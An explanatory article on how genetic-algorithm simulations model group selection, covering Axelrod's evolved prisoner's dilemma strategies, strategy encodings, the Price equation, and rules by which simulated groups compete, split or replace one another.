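# Genetic-algorithm models of group selection: how well they capture human cooperation and conflict

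## What these simulations are and what they try to explain

Genetic-algorithm models of group selection are computer simulations of how social behaviour evolves. Each simulated agent carries a genotype, a string of genes that determines how it behaves, such as whether it helps members of its own group or attacks members of another. Agents whose behaviour benefits them leave more offspring, which inherit their genes with small changes. The agents live in groups, and successful groups grow or replace unsuccessful ones. Researchers run the simulation for many generations and record which behaviours become common. They have used these models to study how people came to cooperate with non-relatives, and whether that cooperation is connected to war.

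### The puzzle of helping and fighting

Fitness is the number of offspring an individual is expected to leave. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's own fitness and raises someone else's. The definition does not depend on intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, and a sterile worker ant counts as an extreme altruist. Natural selection should eliminate a gene for such behaviour, since its carriers leave fewer offspring than neighbours who take the help and give none.

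Biologists explain the ant's behavior by kin selection. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the recipient's gain in offspring, multiplied by the relatedness of the two, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is the chance that they share a gene through common descent. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins, so the gain must be more than twice the loss for a sibling and more than eight times the loss for a cousin. Between people with no recent common ancestor, relatedness is so low that hardly any gain is large enough.

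People help well beyond that range. The economists Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, point to experiments in which subjects give money to strangers and spend their own money to punish people who break social norms, while favouring their own group over outsiders. They argue that hostility to outsiders, which they call parochialism, can leave an individual worse off, much as generosity can. Attacking another group risks death, and merely shunning it means giving up trade, allies and help in a bad year. The opposite of parochialism is tolerance. A parochial altruist is both altruistic towards their own group and hostile to others, and so will fight on the group's behalf. From the archaeological and ethnographic record, Choi and Bowles conclude that conflict between groups could have caused ten times as large a share of deaths among early humans as it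 did in twentieth-century Europe.

### Two games

Modellers usually reduce the problem to a game whose payoffs stand for fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs to the first player are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

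A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, so two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) gives a version in which each payoff is five minus the number of years in prison.

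Repeating the game can favor cooperation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Over a hundred rounds, two steady cooperators score 300 points each, and two steady defectors score 100 each. Players who take turns exploiting each other score only 250 each. More important, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. The strategy called tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against a steady defector, it loses the first round and ties the rest, for a final score of 99 to 104, but two tit-for-tat players score 300 each. Steady defectors therefore do poorly where reciprocators often meet each other.

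Reciprocity works less well when the help goes to a whole group, because nobody can withhold it from a free-rider without withholding it from everyone else too. The public goods game captures this case. Each of n group members may pay a cost c to produce something worth b to the group as a whole, which all n members, the contributor included, share equally. The interesting case is the one Choi and Bowles use:

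b > c > b/n

The first inequality means that a contribution is worth more to the group than it costs, and the second means that the contributor's own share of it is too small to cover that cost. Suppose ten people can each pay 10 to produce 20. If all of them contribute, each receives 20 and nets 10. If one holds back, everyone's share drops to 18, so that person nets 18 and the other nine net 8 each. Holding back raises a person's payoff by c − b/n, here 8, however many others contribute. If all ten hold back for this reason, each nets 0.

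### Losing inside every group and still spreading

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested how altruism could spread despite the disadvantage to the altruist. A tribe with many people who help each other and put the tribe's interests before their own lives would defeat most of its rivals. Biologists call this group selection, meaning a change in how common a trait is because groups with more of it survive, grow or spread better than other groups. It is not obvious how altruists could become more common overall if they do worse than their neighbours in every group.

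An invented example shows how altruists can lose share within every group yet gain it overall. Take two groups of 100 agents, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second, so that altruists make up half the total. Every agent leaves one offspring of its own type plus a bonus equal to the fraction of altruists in its group, and each altruist gives up 0.2 offspring by helping. In the first group, altruists leave 1.6 offspring each and the others 1.8, so the altruists' share falls from 80% to 78%. In the second, the figures are 1.0 and 1.2, and their share falls from 20% to about 17%. But the first group grows to 164 agents and the second only to 116, so the altruists' overall share rises from 50% to nearly 53% (148 of 280).

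The gain depends on how the groups are set up. If each group starts with 50 altruists, their overall share falls to 46%, because neither group outgrows the other. If the original groups are each trimmed back to 100 after reproduction, the share falls to just under 48%. Choi and Bowles fixed the size of their groups in this way so that altruistic groups could gain only by conquest. Even where groups can grow, the advantage runs out if they never mix, split or replace each other, because the altruists' share of the larger group keeps shrinking every generation. For altruism to last, the differences between groups must be renewed at least as fast as selection within groups reduces the altruists' share. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a paper on experiments with Japanese quail, lists the conditions that help most: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and the extinction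 of whole groups without survivors. It adds that most biologists think this combination is rare.

Biologists have argued since the 1960s over how rare group selection is. Vero Wynne-Edwards had explained much animal behaviour as serving the good of the group, including restraint in breeding ahead of food shortages. John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George Williams in 1966 replied that selection between groups is weak. Individuals breed and die much faster than groups do, so a selfish mutant has time to take over a group of altruists, a problem Richard Dawkins later named "subversion from within". Kin selection meanwhile accounted for many of the same facts, and group selection fell into disrepute. It began to recover in the mid-1970s, when David Sloan Wilson and others built models in which it overcame selection within groups. Michael Wade also produced strong group selection effects in laboratory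 populations of flour beetles, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*. The newer versions of group selection are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most cases, if not all, so much of the debate is now about whether the two are rivals at all. Teaching has been slow to follow the revival. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* (2025) examined 33 passages on the controversy in undergraduate biology textbooks and found that 67% did not support selection at several levels, while 9% fully supported it. Kin selection also has critics, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the theory behind it against calls to drop it from textbooks.

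The example above shows the equivalence. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, and the average non-altruist in one that is 32% altruist. Altruists therefore leave 1 + 0.68 − 0.2 = 1.48 offspring on average and the others 1.32, which gives the same 148 and 132 offspring as before without comparing the groups. On either account, altruism can spread only if its benefits go to other altruists more often than they would by chance. The Price equation, a formula that divides a trait's change into a part between groups and a part within them, does the group version of this calculation exactly. A simulation in which altruism spreads therefore can't show which description is right, but it can help answer the more useful question of how large the differences between groups have to be and what could keep them that large.

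### The genetic algorithm

John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and 1970s. It works on a population of strings. Each position in a string is a locus, and each value that can stand there is an allele. In a simple version the alleles are 0 and 1, and the program goes through five steps:

1. It creates an initial population, usually of random strings.
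2. It scores each string. In a social model the agent acts out its genotype, for instance by playing the prisoner's dilemma against the others, and its payoff becomes its fitness.
3. It selects parents, giving strings with higher scores a better chance of reproducing.
4. It recombines the parents by cutting two strings at the same place and swapping the ends. In Mitchell's example, 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third locus, produce 10011111 and 11100100.
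5. It mutates the offspring, flipping an occasional locus at random, with a probability of perhaps one in a thousand.

The offspring then replace their parents, and the program goes back to the second step. Mitchell gives 50 to 500 generations or more as a typical run. Because almost every step involves chance, two runs with identical settings can produce different results, so researchers commonly report averages over many runs.

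The recipe leaves many details open, including how selection works. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, point out that selection can take several forms. A program may discard the lower-scoring half of the population and double the rest, or it may assign offspring in proportion to score. If four agents score 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first rule gives them 2, 2, 0 and 0 offspring, while the second gives them an expected 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The weakest agent's genes vanish at once under the first rule but may persist for generations under the second, even though the game and its payoffs are the same.

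Equations can do some of this work, and where they apply they are easier to check than simulations. But the standard equations describe an infinite, perfectly mixed population with a fixed set of strategies. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, compare equations and simulation in a version of rock-paper-scissors. In the equations, the population cycles forever from nearly all scissors to nearly all rock to nearly all paper, whereas in a simulation of 1,024 agents without mutation, strategies die out permanently until only one is left, and chance determines which. Mutation adds a further difficulty because it keeps producing strategies that the equations don't include. Adami and his colleagues conclude that such cases call for simulated agents, though they also want mathematics to validate the simulations where possible.

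### A search tool and a model of a process

An engineer can use a genetic algorithm to find a good answer, and a scientist can use the same program to study how something came about. Chattoe (1998), in *Just How (Un)realistic are Evolutionary Algorithms as Representations of Social Processes?*, compares the engineer to an animal breeder, who decides in advance what counts as a better cow and measures each new strain against the herd. The programmer similarly writes a fitness function, a rule that scores every string, and the population evolves towards higher scores. Explicit scoring of this kind doesn't exist in nature or society, and Mitchell and Forrest regard it as the least biologically realistic part of the method. They see some improvement in models where an agent's success depends on what other agents do, as when members of an evolving population play against each other.

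When a genetic algorithm is used as a search tool, only the quality of the strategy it finds matters, so the mutation rate can be whatever works best. In a model of evolution or learning, the mutation rate, the number of generations and the rule for who replaces whom are all claims about the world. Chattoe finds these two uses confused in economic models by Jasmina Arifovic and others, in which strings represent firms' decisions about matters such as price. When the simulated markets failed to settle at the equilibrium that economic theory predicts, Arifovic added an extra operator. That would be ordinary tuning in a search, but a model of firms needs some independent reason to think they behave that way, since real markets may not settle either. Chattoe also objects to interpreting recombination as imitation, because it would mean that one firm can observe another's intentions directly and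 copy part of them without error.

Some research uses the genetic algorithm openly as a search method. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes starting from a known social pattern and evolving simulated agents until they reproduce it. This produces a candidate explanation, and often a whole family of them, but the search alone can't show which one operated in history. Other work uses the algorithm both to search and to model evolution. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm to look for good strategies among too many to try one by one, and also treated it as a "minimal genetics" for studying evolution.

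Models of group selection are nearly always meant as models of a process, so a high score for the winning strategy is weak evidence for them. Supporting them requires evidence from outside the program about how large early human groups were, how often people moved between them, how many died in fighting, and how the trait passes from one person to the next. Choi and Bowles took their group sizes and migration rates from research on hunter-gatherers for this reason. They concede that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They claim only that if people did have an inherited disposition to fight for their group, it could have evolved together with altruism and war.

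## Writing a strategy as a string of genes

The modeller first has to decide what the simulated agents' genes stand for. One gene might make its carrier an altruist, or seventy genes might specify an agent's response to every recent history in a repeated game. This choice determines which behaviours can appear in the simulation and how many mutations separate one from another.

### Seventy genes for a repeated game

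Axelrod wanted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that could use the outcomes of the last three rounds. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), so a round has four possible outcomes and three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A strategy is then a lookup table with 64 entries, each giving the move to make after one of those histories. For example, one entry gives the move after three rounds of mutual defection.

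Players have no history to look up in the first round, so Axelrod added six genes that encode both players' moves in three imaginary rounds before the game. The player makes the move that its other 64 genes specify for that history. Each real round then replaces the oldest imaginary one, and by the fourth move the history is entirely real. The total is 64 + 6 = 70 loci with two alleles each, which allows 2^70 strings, or about 1.2 × 10^21. A computer checking a hundred strings per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than 4% of them.

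Axelrod illustrates recombination with two extreme parents, one with seventy Cs and the other with seventy Ds. A cut after the third gene gives one child three Cs followed by 67 Ds, and the other three Ds followed by 67 Cs. (The printed text has three Ds followed by 67 Ds for the second child, a slip that would make it a copy of its parent.)

When an unconditional cooperator is crossed with an unconditional defector, the children's behavior depends on the order of the genes. Suppose the table runs alphabetically, with the oldest round first and the player's own move before the other's, and the six genes for the assumed past come last. The first three genes then cover the histories CC CC CC, CC CC CD and CC CC DC. The first child would cooperate after any of these, but it can reach them only by having cooperated at least twice in the last three rounds. It assumes a past of mutual defection,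 so it defects in every round, like its defecting parent, and never uses its three Cs. The second child assumes a past of mutual cooperation and responds to it by defecting. Against a steady cooperator, it repeats a cycle of two defections and three cooperations, which earns 19 points every five rounds, compared with 15 for mutual cooperation.

### Fixed opponents and evolving ones

Axelrod took the opponents from a computer tournament with 62 entries, which tit for tat had won. Eight of the entries accounted for 98% of the variance in how well strategies scored against the whole field, so he used those eight as fixed opponents. In each generation, twenty individuals each played 151 moves against every opponent, about 24,000 moves in total. An individual with an average score got one mating, one that scored a standard deviation above average got two, and one that scored a standard deviation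 below got none. Each mating produced two offspring, with an average of one crossover and half a mutation per string. A run lasted 50 generations, so it tested at most a thousand of the 10^21 possible strings. Axelrod did forty runs, each from a random start.

In most runs, the strategies that evolved were close to tit for tat. The median individual scored about as well as tit for tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as it 95% of the time. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, defected in response to an unprovoked defection, and returned to cooperation once the other player did.

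In 11 of the 40 runs, the median individual scored substantially higher than tit for tat, which Axelrod defined as at least 450 against tit for tat's 428. Unbroken mutual cooperation would score 453. The strategies in these runs always defected in the first round and sometimes in the second, and used the reply to work out what kind of opponent they faced. They then exploited one of the eight opponents, though this lost them some cooperation with two others, and settled into cooperation with most of the rest. Nobody had submitted a strategy that could do this to the tournament. Axelrod doesn't call them better than tit for tat, however, because they had adapted to opponents that could not themselves evolve. If the opponents reproduced according to their scores, the exploited one would become rare, and the strategies would lose the advantage they gained from exploiting it.

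In another forty runs, each offspring had a single parent, so there was no recombination. Only 5 of these runs beat tit for tat substantially. Axelrod concludes that sexual reproduction helps the search, but 11 runs against 5 is weak evidence. The difference is significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, though a two-tailed test gives a probability of about 9%.

Ten further runs are more relevant to social evolution, because the twenty individuals played each other, so their environment changed as they evolved. At first cooperation declined. Random strategies mostly ignore what the other player does, and defecting scores best against such a player. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed. A few individuals had begun to reciprocate, and they did very well with each other while losing little to the defectors. As they multiplied, the average score rose again.

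### Genes that are never used

Most of the 64 entries in a table may have no effect on a player's moves. A tit-for-tat player always copies the other player's previous move, so after the opening it can meet only 16 of the 64 histories. The other 48 genes can hold anything, so with a suitable assumed past, 2^48 different strings (about 280 trillion) all play tit for tat. Golbeck estimates in *Evolving Strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma* that such a player uses between a quarter and a third of its genes.

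Selection can't maintain a gene that never affects behaviour, so mutations accumulate in it. Golbeck started each game from a random history instead of an inherited one, so play sometimes reached one of these genes and then bore little resemblance to tit for tat. This may partly explain why Golbeck's evolved populations scored only 80% to 82% of the full-cooperation score after 200,000 generations. A control population that reproduced without selection scored 75%. Players who choose at random would also average 75%, since the mean of the four possible scores (3, 0, 5 and 1) is 2.25 and full cooperation scores 3.

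An unused gene can still become uniform across a population. If all agents descend from a few successful ancestors, they also inherit the alleles those ancestors carried at loci that made no difference. Biologists call this hitch-hiking. Axelrod saw it when he compared runs, where a gene might become fixed in one population but not in another, or fixed at the opposite value. An allele shared by every agent at the end of a simulation is therefore not by itself evidence that selection favoured it.

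The assumed past was arbitrary for a different reason. It hardly mattered which past a population had, as long as all its members shared it and the other genes could adapt to it. In the runs against the eight opponents, most populations fixed the six genes for the assumed past early, and the result differed from one population to another.

This early commitment was hard to undo. In a population that assumes three rounds of mutual cooperation before play begins, the gene that controls a player's first move also controls its move after three real rounds of mutual cooperation. A mutation that makes the player defect first therefore also makes it defect whenever cooperation has lasted three rounds. To test an opponent first and then settle down, as the best strategies did, the player would need a different assumed past, and its opening moves would then come from genes that had evolved for other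 situations or for none. Axelrod describes the populations that resembled tit for tat as trapped at a local maximum, better than similar strings but worse than some very different ones. Someone who had done only one run would probably have concluded that reciprocity was the best strategy available.

The way strategies are encoded causes part of that trap. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe the six extra genes as direct instructions for the opening rounds, which differs from Axelrod's account. Their version also has 70 loci, but it would let the first move evolve independently of the move after mutual cooperation.

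### Automata

A finite automaton is a small machine that is always in one of a limited number of states. Each state specifies a move, and also which state comes next if the other player cooperates and which if the other player defects. Miller (1996), in *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies in this form. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, writes an automaton of up to eight states as 25 numbers. The first is the starting state, and each state then has three numbers: its move (1 to cooperate, 0 to defect), the next state after cooperation and the next state after defection. Tit for tat looks like this:

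0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0

The machine starts in state 0, where it cooperates. It stays there as long as the other player cooperates and moves to state 1 when the other player defects. In state 1 it defects until the other player cooperates, then returns to state 0. It never reaches the last six states, so this code also has many neutral genes.

Automata can store information from more than three rounds ago. One with eight states can cooperate until the other player has defected seven times in a row and then defect forever. A table of three-round histories can't do that, because its record is the same after the third defection as after the sixth. Ioannou says that Axelrod's framework excludes strategies based on counting or triggers, which is slightly too strong. The simplest trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player first defects and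 then always defects, does fit in the table, because the player's own defections stay in the record. Some of Axelrod's tables need more than eight states, so each encoding can represent strategies that the other can't.

By choosing a code, the modeller also influences how likely reciprocity is to appear in a random starting population. Counting the strings shows that about one random table in 300,000 plays exactly like tit for tat, against at least one random eight-state automaton in 2,400. The choice of code also changes the effects of mutations. In the automaton above, changing the last number of state 0 from 1 to 0 turns tit for tat into a strategy that always cooperates. In the table, with an assumed past of mutual cooperation, the same change in strategy takes one to seven mutations, depending on the values of six of the unused genes.

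Errors cause automata to use some genes that would otherwise go unused. Miller found that significantly different strategies evolved when players received accurate reports of each other's moves than when the reports were unreliable. Ioannou ran thirty simulations at each error rate, each with thirty automata playing each other for 500 generations. With errors in 1% of moves and 1% of perceptions, or none at all, many different strategies prevailed, and all of them responded to the other player. At 2%, the automaton that always defects prevailed in half the runs. The evolved automata also had fewer usable states as errors became more common.

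### Genes that hold probabilities

A gene can also hold a probability. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, gave each player five genes, one for the chance of cooperating with a new partner and four for the chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. They placed 1,024 players on a grid, set every gene to 0.5 and let each player meet its eight neighbours. A mutation replaced a gene's value with a random number between 0 and 1. At low rates of mutation and turnover the populations became cooperative. These are the average values that evolved, with those of tit for tat for comparison:

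| Previous round | Evolved chance of cooperating | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| None (new partner) | 0.647 | 1 |
| Both cooperated | 0.989 | 1 |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 0.234 | 0 |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 0.318 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0.448 | 0 |

The evolved player reliably cooperates with cooperators and seldom lets itself be exploited twice in a row. It is also willing to keep exploiting a partner who tolerates it, and after mutual defection it cooperates about half the time. A code restricted to C and D can't represent this player. Such a code could represent 32 strategies based on one round of memory, but Iliopoulos and colleagues found none of them among the ancestors they traced.

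Not all of the average gene values reflect selection. While nearly everyone cooperates, the gene for mutual defection hardly matters, so it drifts until defectors invade and it matters again. At most turnover rates, the gene for new partners was used so rarely that it drifted freely between 0 and 1.

Even the number of values a gene can take affected the outcome. In the standard version each gene had 32,768 possible values. When Iliopoulos and colleagues reduced this to two, cooperation survived at higher mutation rates, up to nearly 10% per gene. At some mutation rates, therefore, the same game with the same payoffs produced cooperators when genes had two possible values and defectors when they had 32,768.

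The encoding sometimes changes the path a population takes as it evolves but not where it ends up, as Adami and colleagues found when they evolved agents under different encodings. The agents chose among three actions with probabilities adding up to one. In one version, three genes held the three probabilities, so a mutation in one forced the other two to adjust. In another, two genes held two of the probabilities and the third was whatever remained.

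Encoding a strategy as probabilities suits agents that hesitate or make mistakes, but it takes more genes as memory grows. Adami and colleagues count 5 genes for one round of memory and 21 for two. Three rounds would take 85 on the same plan, which uses separate genes for the opening moves instead of Axelrod's assumed past. Studies of this kind rarely use recombination because the strings are usually so short.

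### One gene for altruism

Models of group selection often use much simpler codes. A single locus may have one allele that makes its carrier an altruist and another that doesn't. Choi and Bowles use two loci, one for altruism and one for parochialism, while Ladley and colleagues use eleven genes in a model of competing groups.

Strategies that respond to individual members need many more genes as the group grows. According to Adami and colleagues, an agent that takes account of its own last move and those of k other members needs 2^(k+1) genes. In a group of ten that is 1,024 genes, even with no memory beyond the last round. An agent that remembers only its own move and how many of the others contributed needs 20. An unconditional altruist needs one, so the modeller can follow the whole process by counting altruists in each group, as in the example of the two groups of 100.

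A single gene also keeps reciprocity out of the model, because its altruists can't stop helping a free-rider or reserve their help for those who return it. If altruism still spreads, the modeller knows that reciprocity was not the reason, which is useful in a study of group selection. The model is less useful for describing people, who constantly adjust their behaviour to whomever they are dealing with. A physicist interviewed in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All* found that agents with a fixed character all became cheaters unless reputation affected their payoffs. Once the agents could be nicer to some partners than to others, there was "cooperation all over the place." A model with one gene for altruism may therefore exaggerate how much people need group selection to cooperate.

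### Strategies the code leaves out

Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006) directly tested the effect of the representation in *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*. They evolved players for the same game using lookup tables, automata, neural networks and several other representations. Cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90% depending on the representation, so a high level of cooperation under a single representation is hard to interpret.

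Leaving strategies out of the genetic code can make cooperation look more stable than it is. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a game lasts four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 12 each, while a steady defector who meets one of them earns 7, from 4 in the first round and 1 in each of three more. If the code contains only these two strategies, a lone defector in a population of tit-for-tat players always does worse than they do.

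A strategy that always cooperates also earns 12 among tit-for-tat players, so selection neither favours nor removes it, and its share drifts by chance. A defector earns 16 against an unconditional cooperator and 7 against a tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, a rare defector averages 16x + 7(1 − x), which exceeds 12 once x is above 5/9. Drift can take the population past that point, and then defection spreads. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds that unconditional cooperators may have an advantage over tit for tat if keeping track of the other player's moves takes energy.

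So cooperation can look stable because the code lacks the defector, an obvious gap, or because it lacks the harmless cooperator that lets the defector in, which is much easier to miss. In a short run, cooperation can look about as stable if the code contains both strategies but one is very hard to reach by mutation.

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to outdo every rare mutant. Adding more strategies to a model therefore will not eventually produce a safe one. Many strategies are neutrally stable, which means that no rare mutant does better but some do equally well and can drift in. If the game is likely enough to continue, some of these neutral mutants then allow others to spread. The same process can end defection. A version of tit for tat that defects first can drift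 into a population of defectors because it behaves exactly like them there. Once it is common, a strategy that opens with two rounds of cooperation can spread.

To check this in simulation, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses automata with no upper limit on the number of states. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. In populations above 500, invasions that a neutral mutant had made possible accounted for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium. The paper concludes that cleverer strategies will not end the cycles, though the way mutation produces new strategies can change how much cooperation occurs.

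Recent work uses richer strategies than tables and automata. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes agents that infer what others want from their behaviour and value others' payoffs to the extent that the others seem to do the same. In an evolutionary contest, these agents beat existing automata and sustained cooperation. This is good evidence that a richer code can make cooperation easier to evolve, although beating existing strategies is a weaker test than surviving mutants that nobody has thought of.

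Models of group selection have had less of this kind of testing, and their codes are usually much smaller. The risk still applies to them. In a model of an experiment in Papua New Guinea, cooperation collapsed when the modellers added a third dimension to the agents' strategies.

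## Making groups compete as well as individuals

Besides choosing what the genes stand for, the modeller has to decide how a group's success affects whose genes appear in the next generation. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different results. The Price equation helps compare these methods by separating selection between groups from selection within groups.

### The Price equation at two levels

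George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published the equation in 1970. For groups it takes this form in *The Price Equation Program*:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

The share of altruists in a group is p, and Δp is the change in that share over one generation. The group's relative fitness is w, so a group with w = 1.1 leaves 10% more offspring per member than the population average. The left side is the change in the altruists' share of the whole population. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures selection between groups and is positive if groups with more altruists are fitter. The last term is the average change within groups, weighted by each group's fitness.

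The first section's example had two equal groups, one with 80% altruists and the other with 20%. If the benefit and cost of helping are both halved, an agent's fitness is 1 + 0.5p, minus 0.1 if the agent is an altruist.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altruists | 80% | 20% |
| Fitness of an altruist | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Fitness of a non-altruist | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average fitness | 1.32 | 1.08 |
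| Relative fitness (w) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of altruists in the next generation | 78.8% | 18.5% |

The first group is 0.1 above the average in relative fitness and 0.3 above it in its share of altruists. The second is equally far below on both, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.030. The change in altruists' share within each group, weighted by the group's relative fitness, is 1.1 × (−0.0121) in the first and 0.9 × (−0.0148) in the second. Both come to −0.013, so their average does too. Adding this to the covariance gives +0.017, so altruists rise from 50% to 51.7% of the population even though their share falls in both groups.

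The same arithmetic gives a general condition for fitness of this kind. Write b for the benefit (0.5) and c for the cost (0.1). The between-group part is proportional to b − c times the variance between groups, and the within-group part to c times the variance within them. Geneticists call the between-group share of the total variance F_ST. It is 0 if all groups are alike and 1 if each group is uniform and different from the others. Altruism spreads if

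F_ST > c/b

In the example, F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, which is above 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the groups had 70% and 30% altruists instead, F_ST would be 0.16, and the altruists' overall share would fall to 49.6%.

Chance alone creates some difference between groups, but not enough for altruism to evolve. If a modeller assigns agents at random to groups of n, the expected F_ST is 1/n, and the condition becomes b/n > c. Helping would then spread only if an agent's own share of the benefit exceeded the cost of helping, in which case helping would leave the agent better off and wouldn't be altruism.

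### What the two parts can't show

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds in every model but yields no predictions by itself. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that van Veelen and colleagues complained that it resembles a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly this, and he values the equation as a general definition of selection. In a simulation, the equation is a way to break down the change that occurs, and *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism* uses it to measure selection within and among colonies of simulated individuals.

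The Price equation can mislead about causes. Suppose a gene protects its carriers from a disease, giving them a fitness of 1.2 against 1 for everyone else, and does nothing for their neighbours. In the same two groups, the between-group part of the change is +0.016 and the within-group part is +0.029. More than a third of the change counts as selection between groups, even though the first group does better only because more of its members are protected. For this reason, *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, instead uses contextual analysis, which regresses each individual's fitness on both its own trait and its group's average. For the protective gene, the group's average would have no effect. For the altruists, it would have an effect of 0.5, and the individual's own trait an effect of −0.1.

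Gardner objects that contextual analysis still treats the individual as the thing selected, so it doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense. The disagreement is partly about what people want to explain. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group selection models. Of the 68 that discussed whether group selection and kin selection are equivalent, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 3 rejected it outright, and most of the rest said it depended on the case.

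### Four rules for competition between groups

Martins and Nomura distinguish models in which groups affect their members' fitness from models in which the groups themselves survive, reproduce or die out. The two groups in the example show how much the choice of rule matters.

When emigration is unequal, successful groups contribute more people to the population. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* describes a version in which each group's size changes in proportion to its relative payoff. The first group would grow from 50% to 55% of the population, and the altruists' share would rise to the 51.7% already calculated.

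Under a splitting rule, groups grow to a maximum size and then divide, and another group dies out to keep the number of groups constant. If the two groups kept growing by 32% and 8% per generation, the first would double in 2.5 generations and the second in nine. Splitting also creates new differences between groups, especially when the groups are small. When 20 agents, half of them altruists, divide at random into two groups of ten, about 18% of the splits put at least seven altruists in one group. When 200 agents, half of them altruists, divide into two groups of 100, the altruists almost never split as unevenly as 70 to 30. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) varied the randomness of splitting directly and found that more randomness led to more cooperation.

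Under a contest rule, two groups meet and a copy of the winner replaces the loser, as in war. Robert Boyd and colleagues used such a rule in a 2003 simulation, where a group with a share x of cooperators beat a group with a share y with probability ½ + (x − y)/2. A group with 80% cooperators would beat one with 20% four times out of five, so the expected share of cooperators after one contest is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The two groups are then identical, so a second contest between them would change nothing.

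The most drastic rule ranks the groups and replaces the worst with complete copies of the best. Here it would raise the share of altruists from 50% to 80% in one step.

The same two groups with the same payoffs can end a round of competition with 51.7%, 68% or 80% altruists, depending on the replacement rule the modeller chooses. The modeller also decides how often rounds take place, which matters just as much. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of whole-group trait altruism in microbial populations* notes that selection on whole groups is often imposed artificially. The breeder William Muir did this when he selected hens by their group's output instead of their own. Hens bred for their individual output had become aggressive and often died early, while Muir's lived normal lifespans and laid more eggs. His results show that strong group selection works, but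 nobody ranked and copied early human groups. A model of human evolution therefore needs evidence that groups replaced each other in the way its rule describes.

### A simple condition for groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006) found a simple condition under which altruism evolves when groups split. At each step, one agent from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff. An altruist pays c to produce a benefit b that the other members of its group share. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it either splits, with a small probability q, or loses a random member. If it splits, a random group dies out, so the number of groups stays at m. For large n and m, selection favours altruism if

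b/c > 1 + n/m

The benefit must be more than 1.1 times the cost with 100 groups of up to 10 agents, but more than 11 times the cost with 10 groups of up to 100 agents.

The condition comes from the chances of two successive takeovers. A single altruist's descendants must first take over their own group, and that group's descendants must then take over the population. If the gene had no effect, the chances would be 1/n and 1/m. Altruism lowers the first chance by a fraction proportional to (n − 1)c + b, where the b appears because everyone in the group except the altruist can receive its help. Altruism raises the second chance by a fraction proportional to (m − 1)(b − c), because a group of altruists grows faster and splits more often. The gain exceeds the loss if b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to the simpler formula when there are many groups. The required b/c rises with group size,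 which increases the loss in the first takeover, and falls with the number of groups, which increases the gain in the second.

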